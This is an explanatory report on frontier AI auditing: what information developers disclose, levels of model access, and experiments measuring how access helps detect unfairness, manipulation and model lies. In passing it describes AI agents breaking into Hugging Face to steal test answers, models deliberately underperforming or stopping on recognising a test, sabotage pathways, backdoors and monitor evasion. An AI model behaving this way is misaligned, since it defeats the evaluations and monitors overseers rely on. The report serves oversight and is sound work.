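# What AI Developers Must Disclose to Auditors, and How Auditors Can Tell Whether It Is Complete

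## What is an AI audit, and why does it depend on the developer's disclosure?

In an AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to check the developer's claims or systems against a stated question or standard. The term covers many kinds of work. New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers make hiring decisions. A few specialist organisations examine the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for abilities that could do large-scale harm. Work on frontier models is still new. In January 2024 there were no widely adopted norms for conducting AI audits, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

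*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a fuller definition, in which a frontier AI audit combines verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a model, a system or a company. The audit relies on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer holds nearly all of that information, so the audit's value depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

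### Tests, scores and reviews

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. The developer's security staff have probably tried the model on a practice network already. This internal test may be excellent, since nobody knows the model better. But the same company chose the task, judged the result and wants to sell the product. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

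A benchmark score gives an auditor even less information, since it is only the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model solved. If the model solved none of 40 hacking problems, it may lack the skill, it may have refused despite having the skill, or a filter may have blocked its answers. OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations test into three groups: whether a model can plausibly do something at all, how well safeguards hold up, and how systems compare. It wants evaluation reports to specify which claim the test was designed for and what evidence there is that the result is valid, neither of which a score alone provides.

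An audit is harder to distinguish from a review of a developer's own report. Some developers now ask outsiders to criticise their risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how dangerous their models are. Much of this work has gone to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging work in ways that led to catastrophe, and had described nine pathways by which this might happen. METR graded the reasoning and the adequacy of the evidence for each major claim, and agreed that the risk was low.

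Such a review checks claims, as an audit does, but the developer has picked the questions. A reviewer can push back, but most of its effort still goes into examining the developer's argument. METR, for example, objected that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the chance of a model steering the direction of safety research, as opposed to botching individual experiments. In an independent assessment, the outsider chooses the question and makes the argument. METR published one of each about Anthropic on the same day in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) evaluated what Anthropic had written on the subject in August. In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk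 from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why METR has declined to be called an auditor

METR has said publicly that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits, and described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under nondisclosure agreements, METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a decision to release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, METR's staff (then a team inside the Alignment Research Center) could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen tasks, and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR added that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an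 auditor.

Some of these reasons have weakened. METR now publishes its findings and has much more access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint study, and none of them had a right to approve the resulting industry-level report. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the process and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

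Funding is a smaller part of the problem. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It still describes its work with developers as evaluations, incident investigations and published assessments, and "evaluator" is a more exact term for it than "auditor".

### What the developer knows and the auditor does not

An auditor relies on the developer to disclose how it trained a model, which tests it ran, which results it set aside and what went wrong along the way. Otherwise, the auditor knows only what it can find by testing. For the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic supplied all of METR's non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with staff.

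How much an auditor needs the developer's disclosure depends on the claim. Suppose the developer claims that the model cannot break into a practice network. If the auditor gets the model to do it, that refutes the claim without further documents. If every attempt fails, the auditor has learned much less, because the model may be incapable of it, or the auditor may have used the wrong tools, given up too early or had a weaker version. Most safety claims are, like this one, about what a model cannot do. To judge one, the auditor has to know what others have tried, with which version of the model, and what came closest to working.

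Outsiders can test a public product without the developer's help, and they do find real faults. Brundage and colleagues expect such testing to become less informative because developers may run their most dangerous systems only in-house, and may publish less about risks and safeguards to avoid helping attackers. They also expect problems with the tests themselves. When several models work together on a hard problem, testers can learn little from the final output about how the models produced it, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

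The same authors propose grading audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, while at the highest it could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Since then, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

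### Four kinds of access

The standard terms for an auditor's access to a model come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits. Each kind of access gives the auditor a different way to test the claim that the model cannot break into a network.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The auditor can test the model on practice networks, reword the instructions, and try known ways of getting around refusals. But it cannot separate the model from any filters around it, so it may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a capability or the filters are blocking it. It can also try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluations worked this way as of January 2026.

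Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. Suppose the model picks a useless command at the decisive step of the break-in. The probabilities might show that the right command had a one-in-five chance of being picked. A patient attacker would then get through by repeating the attempt. Brundage and colleagues also include the chain of thought in grey-box access. This is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An auditor reading it might find that the model had recognised the network as a test and decided to stop.

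White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations, and fine-tune the model. The auditor can train it further on network intrusion to see whether it has a dormant skill. This matters for a claim that the model "cannot" do something, because a thief who stole the weights could train it the same way. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate form of access, "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy it.

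Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model and the company, including training data and methods, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the results of internal tests. It differs in kind from access to the model, because on its own it does not let the auditor query the model. But it can show the auditor where to test further, for example by including the record of an internal test in which another team, using better tools, got the model halfway into the network. Its depth ranges from a short public summary of a model to full records of its training and testing.

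While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that source code is of limited use, since it reveals little about what a trained model can do, but the argument does not apply to weights, fine-tuning or test records. Experiments are needed to determine how much each kind of access improves an audit's findings. Whatever they show, the audit report has to state what access the auditors had, because a result such as "the model failed every test" means something different after black-box testing than after fine-tuning.

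### Complete, accurate and comprehensible

Access determines what the auditor may look at, but the material itself can still be incomplete, inaccurate or incomprehensible. A disclosure is complete if it leaves out nothing that could change the auditor's conclusion, and accurate if what it states is true. It is comprehensible if a competent auditor can work out, in the time available, what the material means and how it bears on the claim.

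Suppose the developer hands over records of 300 attempted break-ins, all of which failed. The records are accurate and clear, but they omit a later run in which a different team got the model into the network in 6 of 50 attempts. The disclosure would lead the auditor to the wrong answer.

The developer could also include both runs and explain them well, but state that all safeguards were off during the first 300 attempts when a filter was blocking some of the model's commands. Nothing would be missing, but one statement would be false, and the auditor would mistake the filter's effect for a lack of ability in the model. A developer can make such an error without lying. During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure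 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In a third version, the disclosure is complete and true, but it arrives as 80,000 unlabelled log files in which success is marked by a code that no document explains. The 6 break-ins are somewhere in those files, and an auditor with two weeks will probably not find them. Real failures of comprehensibility tend to be milder. METR complained in 2025 that Anthropic had not made clear how it rated the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data, so readers could not check the rating it gave.

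Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, because an auditor can inspect a false statement or a muddled file but has nothing to inspect when something is left out. METR found Anthropic's evidence "reasonably complete", meaning there were few areas where a little more information or investigation could have significantly changed its opinion. That is a sensible test, but an evaluator can apply it only to gaps it can think of.

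No developer can hand over everything, so auditors consider a disclosure complete if it includes every material fact. A fact is material if knowing it could change the auditor's conclusion, as the 6 break-ins could and the colour of the server racks could not. METR (2026) used this idea when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and promised a further review if changes to the public version materially affected METR's opinions.

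A scope limitation is something the auditor needed to examine but could not, and the audit report should state it. If the developer in the example refuses to let the auditor fine-tune the model, the auditor may still report that the model failed every test, but must add that the audit could not check for skills that further training might bring out. METR recorded such a limitation in 2025, when it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next.

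### What the auditor sees and what the public reads

A developer can disclose information to an auditor without publishing it. Anthropic gives the usual reasons for doing so. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

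What an auditor sees can differ greatly from what the public sees. In its November 2026 assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, so the redactions did not weaken the basis for its judgement, but they left the public unable to check it. An unredacted audit report, on the other hand, may rest on very little evidence because the developer showed the auditor very little. The extent of the redactions is therefore a poor guide to how much the auditor saw. METR's terms with Anthropic partly addressed this problem by giving METR the right to tell readers whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

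## What information does an auditor need from a developer?

Sixteen AI companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 to give trusted outsiders, such as their home governments, more detail about risk than they publish. The wording quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) does not specify what this detail should be. Several groups of researchers have since listed what auditors and evaluators need. Their lists differ because they had different kinds of work in mind.

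### The main published lists

The longest list, in an appendix to Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, names nearly 40 sources of information. They range from model weights and records of computing power to board minutes, user complaints and casual conversations with employees. Few audits would need all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* matches access to its four levels of assurance, and each level includes the access of the levels below it. The first row of the table mentions elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance.

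| Level | What the developer provides | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the model to query, its chain of thought, safety filters the auditor can switch off, an organisation chart, written statements about training | Skills that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, information on past incidents, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
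| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody designing the checks knew about |

At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, which can reveal that the company reported only the favourable ones.

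*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower task, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. It sorts the evidence into four categories. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information covers the written processes for carrying out those intentions. Operational information comes from watching and talking to the people who do the work, and technical information comes from the models and the systems around them.

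*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to internal auditors, who report to the company's board, and considers what an audit loses without each. From structural information alone, an auditor can learn what the company intends, which may differ from what it does. Without operational information, an auditor can judge whether a safety process is well designed but not whether it works in practice. Without technical information, an auditor cannot give assurance about the model itself. Procedural documents are sometimes enough to answer a limited question. The paper gives the example of METR, which reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether its gpt-oss-120b model could become dangerous after hostile fine-tuning. METR made recommendations about the method without seeing the weights or running its own tests.

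Sources draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Homewood and colleagues count the details of an incident as procedural information and rate incident reports low in confidentiality. Gomez and colleagues count incident records as operational information and rate them medium to high in sensitivity. An auditor whose contract promised "procedural information" might therefore disagree with the company about what it owed.

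*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers only outside tests for dangerous abilities. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal tests, and safeguards, and a developer can disclose each at three depths. For internal tests, the shallowest is a yes-or-no statement about what the developer found. The next adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the deepest is full reports and transcripts.

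Auditors also need enough time, because they can find only obvious problems when rushed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

METR gave its views in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* in June 2025, and added a proposal for investigating incidents in July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's July proposal starts with something a model has done, while most of the other lists are meant for checking a claim or a policy. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents'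 reasoning developed, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. The investigators would then look for the cause in training.

To find the root cause of an AI agent's misbehaviour, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Investigators would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data with automated classifiers. In a more thorough investigation, they might remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

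The lists from the three research groups outside METR all include test results, documentation of safeguards, and some way of querying the model. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent lists would be, because Homewood is an author of all three papers, and Brundage and colleagues adapted their appendix from the table that Homewood and colleagues had published. The lists differ mostly because their purposes differ. Charnock and colleagues leave out board minutes, staff interviews and computing records, which matter little for measuring what one model can do, while Brundage and colleagues include them because they want to audit the whole company.

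They also use the same labels for different things. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access and the chain of thought as black-box access. Many others class fine-tuning as white-box, and some class the chain of thought as grey-box. An access agreement should therefore list the specific items it covers, since the two sides could understand "grey-box access" quite differently.

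### What an auditor cannot answer without each kind of information

An auditor given a single model and its name cannot tell whether it is the model the claim is about. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators test may differ too much from the one the public gets. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights the safety team tested with those of the weights in use. The auditor also needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Without one, the auditor may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, help the auditor see when an ability appeared and whether it was still growing.

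Information about training data helps the auditor work out what a model may have learned. Charnock and colleagues propose a basic level of disclosure, in which the developer says which "dual-use" topics (those with both harmless and harmful applications) it included or excluded, and a fuller level, in which it estimates how much dual-use material got past the filters. In January 2026, they found no sign that any frontier company had gone beyond the basic level.

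The auditor also needs to know what the training rewarded, because a model can learn to look safe without being safe. If training penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its chain of thought is poor evidence that it has none. Anthropic's correction during the 2025 sabotage review concerned this kind of training pressure, and METR could not have discovered that pressure by querying the model. After an incident, the auditor needs to know whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, strengthened the behaviour.

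When a model fails a test, the result is hard to interpret without a record of how the developer tried to elicit the capability. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps, can change performance greatly even if the model stays the same. An auditor therefore needs the prompts, tools, settings and time limits that the developer used. Without them, it cannot judge how hard the developer tried, and may use its limited time repeating the same weak attempt.

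An auditor needs internal test results to learn whether anyone has already found something that contradicts the claim. The failures matter most, including tests that broke, tests the company dropped and results it could not explain. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Charnock and colleagues classify such a statement as the minimal form of disclosure. It is useful, but the developer has decided what counts as a contradiction. With full reports, the auditor could decide that, and could also see whether the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on. Testing only that way can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after an attacker got around them.

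To check claims about safeguards, an auditor needs a list of the filters and monitors, their error rates, the thresholds at which they act and, ideally, the chance to attack them. Charnock and colleagues include the design and performance figures of safety filters even in their lowest level of access, because outside evaluators cannot otherwise assess whether the filters work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given more than this to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, including known vulnerabilities and the scores that filters assigned. Direct testing can reveal further weaknesses. METR (2026) reported that a researcher working inside Anthropic was able, with modest effort, to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

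Incident logs are the main evidence of whether a safety claim has already failed outside the laboratory. They should include near misses, such as attacks that a filter blocked at the last step, because these show how attackers behave and which defences are stopping them. Auditors also need the logs to check whether the company fixed the cause of an incident or only the symptom. A company may still limit an investigation to part of what happened. METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in focused on one week in July and excluded OpenAI's planned remediation and earlier incidents during training. Both are relevant to questions in METR's own July list.

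An auditor can use computing records to look for models that the company has not disclosed. Training a large model uses a great deal of computing power, so the auditor can compare the computing power used by the declared training runs with the total used by the company's machines. If the declared runs account for 70% of the total, the remaining 30% might be ordinary product use, or it might include training an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues consider this comparison technically hard to do well and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust.

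Decision records show whether test results affected what the company did. Gomez and colleagues would have an auditor look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection. Meeting summaries are a poor substitute for full minutes because a summary can report the decision and leave out the dissent.

Even complete records do not show an auditor how people behave under pressure. Before the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing relied on some of its own employees to represent the aviation regulator's interests. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. An auditor would be unlikely to find this in a process manual, but might learn it from interviews. Homewood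 and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but may also censor themselves for fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement. They suggest interviewing staff privately and explaining clearly what staff may say.

### Working backwards from one claim

An auditor can use the published lists to check for forgotten categories, but the lists don't specify what to request for a given claim. To decide that, the auditor does better to start with the claim and ask what would have to be true for the evidence to support it.

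Consider again the developer who claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. Suppose its evidence is 40 failed attempts on a practice network. The conclusion depends on at least seven assumptions, any of which could be false even if the record of the attempts is accurate.

| Assumption | Smallest disclosure that would test it | What would undermine the claim |
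|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model it is releasing | Fingerprints of both sets of weights, and a list of changes between them | Further training after the test |
| The model tried, and nothing blocked it | Transcripts of the attempts, with chain of thought, and a helpful-only version with filters off | Refusals, blocked commands, or signs of deliberate failure |
| The testers got its best performance | The prompts, tools and limits they used, and permission to fine-tune | A large gain from better tools or a little training |
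| The practice network was a fair test | A working copy of the network | A fault that made success impossible, or defences tougher than those in the claim |
| Forty attempts were enough | How far each attempt got | Several attempts that failed only at the last step |
| No other test came out differently | An index of all tests of hacking ability on this model and close relatives, and relevant entries from the incident log | One successful break-in |
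| Customers cannot add what the testers lacked | The tools and fine-tuning that customers will get | A product feature more powerful than the tools in the test |

An auditor needs to know the number of attempts because a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the model's chance of success. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^40, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%. Forty straight failures are therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds about once in 14 attempts. An attacker who let such a model try 50 times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need roughly 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit on *p* down to 1%.

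More attempts are one remedy, but they take time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can also get more precise estimates from fewer samples if they see the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs. Deeper model access could therefore partly replace a larger set of test results, but more information often cannot replace deeper access. For example, a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the entire training dataset.

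Disclosure is least able to settle the assumption that testers elicited a model's best performance. No document can prove this, because someone may later devise a better method. A record of the developer's elicitation attempts lets the auditor continue from where the developer stopped, and then try fine-tuning. If neither improves performance much, the assumption becomes more credible, but the auditor should report the result as applying only to the methods tried.

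The seven disclosures leave out many items on the published lists. The auditor does not need an organisation chart or board minutes to find out whether this model can break into a network. A detailed breakdown of the training data might suggest where to look, but it would not establish whether any of the assumptions is true.

A small change in the developer's claim can greatly change what the auditor needs. If the developer says *none* of its models can break into such a network, the auditor needs a list of unreleased models and computing records to check that list against. If it says customers cannot use the *product* for a break-in, the model's raw ability matters less, and the auditor needs the filters, their error rates and the rules for who may switch them off. If the developer says it would have withheld a more dangerous model, testing the current one does not help much, and the auditor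 needs evidence from past decisions and interviews with the people who made or opposed them.

### Should auditors simply ask for everything?

Developers have good reasons to resist very broad requests. Homewood and colleagues note that managers have to negotiate terms, lawyers have to oversee the documents, and employees have to spend time in interviews. Reviews take longer when the information is scattered across teams, and some costs do not shrink with the scope of the review, so small companies may be unable to afford one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their first level could cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second level $1 million or more, and continuous audits at the top levels several million dollars a year.

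Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits divert safety and engineering staff with requests for documents, walkthroughs and follow-up. They also mention "assurance fatigue" as a risk. The auditor, meanwhile, may gain little from receiving a large amount of material. Charnock and colleagues observe that more information is less valuable when the evaluation period is short, because evaluators are unlikely to be able to use it. A company could therefore supply every item on a list and still leave the auditor unable to find the file that matters most.

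These are strong objections to using a long inventory as a standard request, but they apply much less to requests derived from a claim. In the example, the auditor can tell the developer why it wants each item and what result would count against the claim. If the developer considers an item too sensitive, the two sides can look for another way to test the same assumption. Brundage and colleagues likewise want access to be proportional to the expected risk and the level of assurance, with independent mediation when the two sides disagree about a request.

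*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree, before a review begins, which systems, information and staff the evaluators need to assess the relevant safety claims. This makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the findings become uncomfortable. The paper also recommends a way for evaluators to request more access later, since nobody can predict every need and very restrictive terms could stop evaluators from following up unexpected findings. In the network example, an unexplained gap in the test index would justify asking for computing records that were not in the original request.

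Even with that mechanism, starting from the developer's claims has a serious weakness, because the developer chooses what to claim. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm this with a handful of documents and learn almost nothing about the risk. They therefore also want auditors to assess companies against outside standards and good practice. An auditor can break down a standard's requirements into assumptions in the same way as a developer's claims.

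Auditors also have reason to ask for some general information regardless of the claim they are checking. Organisation charts, safety policies and lists of models are easy to provide, and they help an auditor notice what it has failed to ask about. Gomez and colleagues call structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access, because audits are hard to plan without it and sharing it carries only modest risk. Requests for more sensitive material, such as weights or the details of safety filters, need a specific justification, and auditors often need a secure way to examine it.

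An auditor that gets less information than a claim requires can still do useful work if it reports what it lacked. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the outset that the review relied solely on Anthropic's internal August report and was "relatively lightweight". The reviewers could examine the argument and evidence in that report, but they had no separate records they could use to check for omissions.

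## How much does deeper access improve an audit's findings?

The current debate over access began in early 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had been mostly black-box. Companies resist giving auditors more access because the weights and training methods are valuable secrets. Whether auditors should press for more depends on how much it would change their findings. Casper and colleagues had to infer the answer from research on attacks and interpretability. Since then, several groups have run experiments comparing auditors with different access.

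### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued mainly that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs are worth trying, so they tend to miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger, such as backdoors. The researchers also warned that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

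White-box access lets auditors calculate some attacks instead of guessing them. They can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the model's internal state would change the output. Researchers used an open model's weights to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models.

Internal activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics can, with black-box access, only collect examples in which it does not seem to pander, but with white-box access can also test whether classifiers can predict from the activations if a user is conservative or liberal. If none can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues also argued for access to fine-tuning, which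 can bring out dormant skills, and to documents, which help auditors trace a fault to its cause.

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues see less need for deeper access. In *Auditing AI*, they conclude that black-box access to the finished model is often "more than enough", although they would add carefully chosen information about its training. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car behaves without an inspection of each part. For example, an auditor can test a hiring system for discrimination by sending it applications. The training data cannot settle the question, because a developer can use the same data to build a discriminatory system or a fair one.

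The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because they are concerned with different faults. Discrimination shows up in a system's ordinary decisions, so an auditor can measure it by sampling them. A backdoor might affect only one input in billions, so sampling would probably miss it.

Experiments have now tested some of the 2024 claims, and the claim about fine-tuning has held up well. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning recovered suppressed knowledge at least as well as the best input-only attack in 64 of 65 models, although all 65 came from one small base model. The evidence on reading a model's internals is more mixed.

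### Varying access, queries and computing power together

An auditor who cannot see inside a model might make up for it by asking more questions or analysing the answers more thoroughly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying access, data and computing power together.

In the experiments, the researchers use a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. The probe receives the information available at a given level of access and produces a finding, such as "this reply is a lie". The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer, then score it on cases it has not seen.

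At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the numbers behind the output, such as the probability of each word in a reply. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researchers also varied the amount of data, measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and the computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe. They trained probes at every combination of access, data and computing power, with 64 runs for each combination to separate real differences from luck.

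They did this for three audit tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimates how differently a classifier treats two groups. If the classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately made some fairer than others. They scored each probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap.
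- **Manipulation.** The auditor sends a query, but the developer secretly runs a different input and reports that response instead. The probe has to tell honest responses from swapped ones, across 1,500 small classifiers.
- **Lies.** The probe reads replies from four large language models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and decides which are lies. Each model had answered whether a simple statement was true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

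For manipulation and lies, the measure is AUROC. For lies, this is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What helped in each task

More access reduced the error in the fairness estimates by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is sampling error. With 50 queries per group, subtracting one average from the other gives a standard error of up to 0.1, and halving that takes four times as many queries.

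The benefit of computing power in this task is less convincing. The probe's input grew with the number of queries, so the smallest probes could have only one or two artificial neurons in each layer. A real auditor would need very little computing power to do the subtraction.

Access mattered most for detecting manipulation. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information that later layers have lost. The total is only about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. More queries helped up to about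 100 per classifier, while larger probes rarely helped.

How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer swapped in the most similar input that got the opposite prediction. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, so an auditor who could see the score caught nearly all of the swaps. In the main experiment, the developer also matched the size of the score, which made access to the hidden layers much more useful to the auditor. A developer who fabricated the activations would be even harder to catch, but the study did not test this.

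For detecting lies, access to a single hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit. The table shows the largest probe's AUROC, averaged across the four language models.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
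| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score. The differences between models were bigger. With a smaller probe, the text alone gave a score of 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Gemma.

These high scores apply to only one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also tested the same probes on lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose an answer it had not given in a neutral setting, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong answers, probes with full access scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Probes that saw only the text and the word probabilities did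 better, at 0.57 and 0.56. More training data also often made the problem worse.

This is probably because the probes had learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. The researchers withheld the instruction from the probe but not from the language model, so traces of it may have remained in the model's hidden layers. An auditor worried that a model will lie without being told to should therefore put little weight on the 0.99.

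### The exchange rate between access and data

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. A level curve joins combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) is the quality an auditor can reach with access *a*, *n* queries and computing power *c*, the level curve for 0.88 contains every combination for which *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) = 0.88.

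A level curve shows the exchange rate between two resources, which is how much of one makes up for losing some of the other. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for computing power, for example, more computing power does not improve the audit.

On Mistral's model, for example, the largest probe scored 0.883 when it saw the text and word probabilities of 3,000 transcripts. When it also saw one hidden layer, it reached 0.884 with only 180 transcripts. An auditor without the hidden layer therefore needed nearly 17 times as many transcripts to get about the same score. If Mistral refused to reveal the layer, it could in principle offer the extra transcripts instead.

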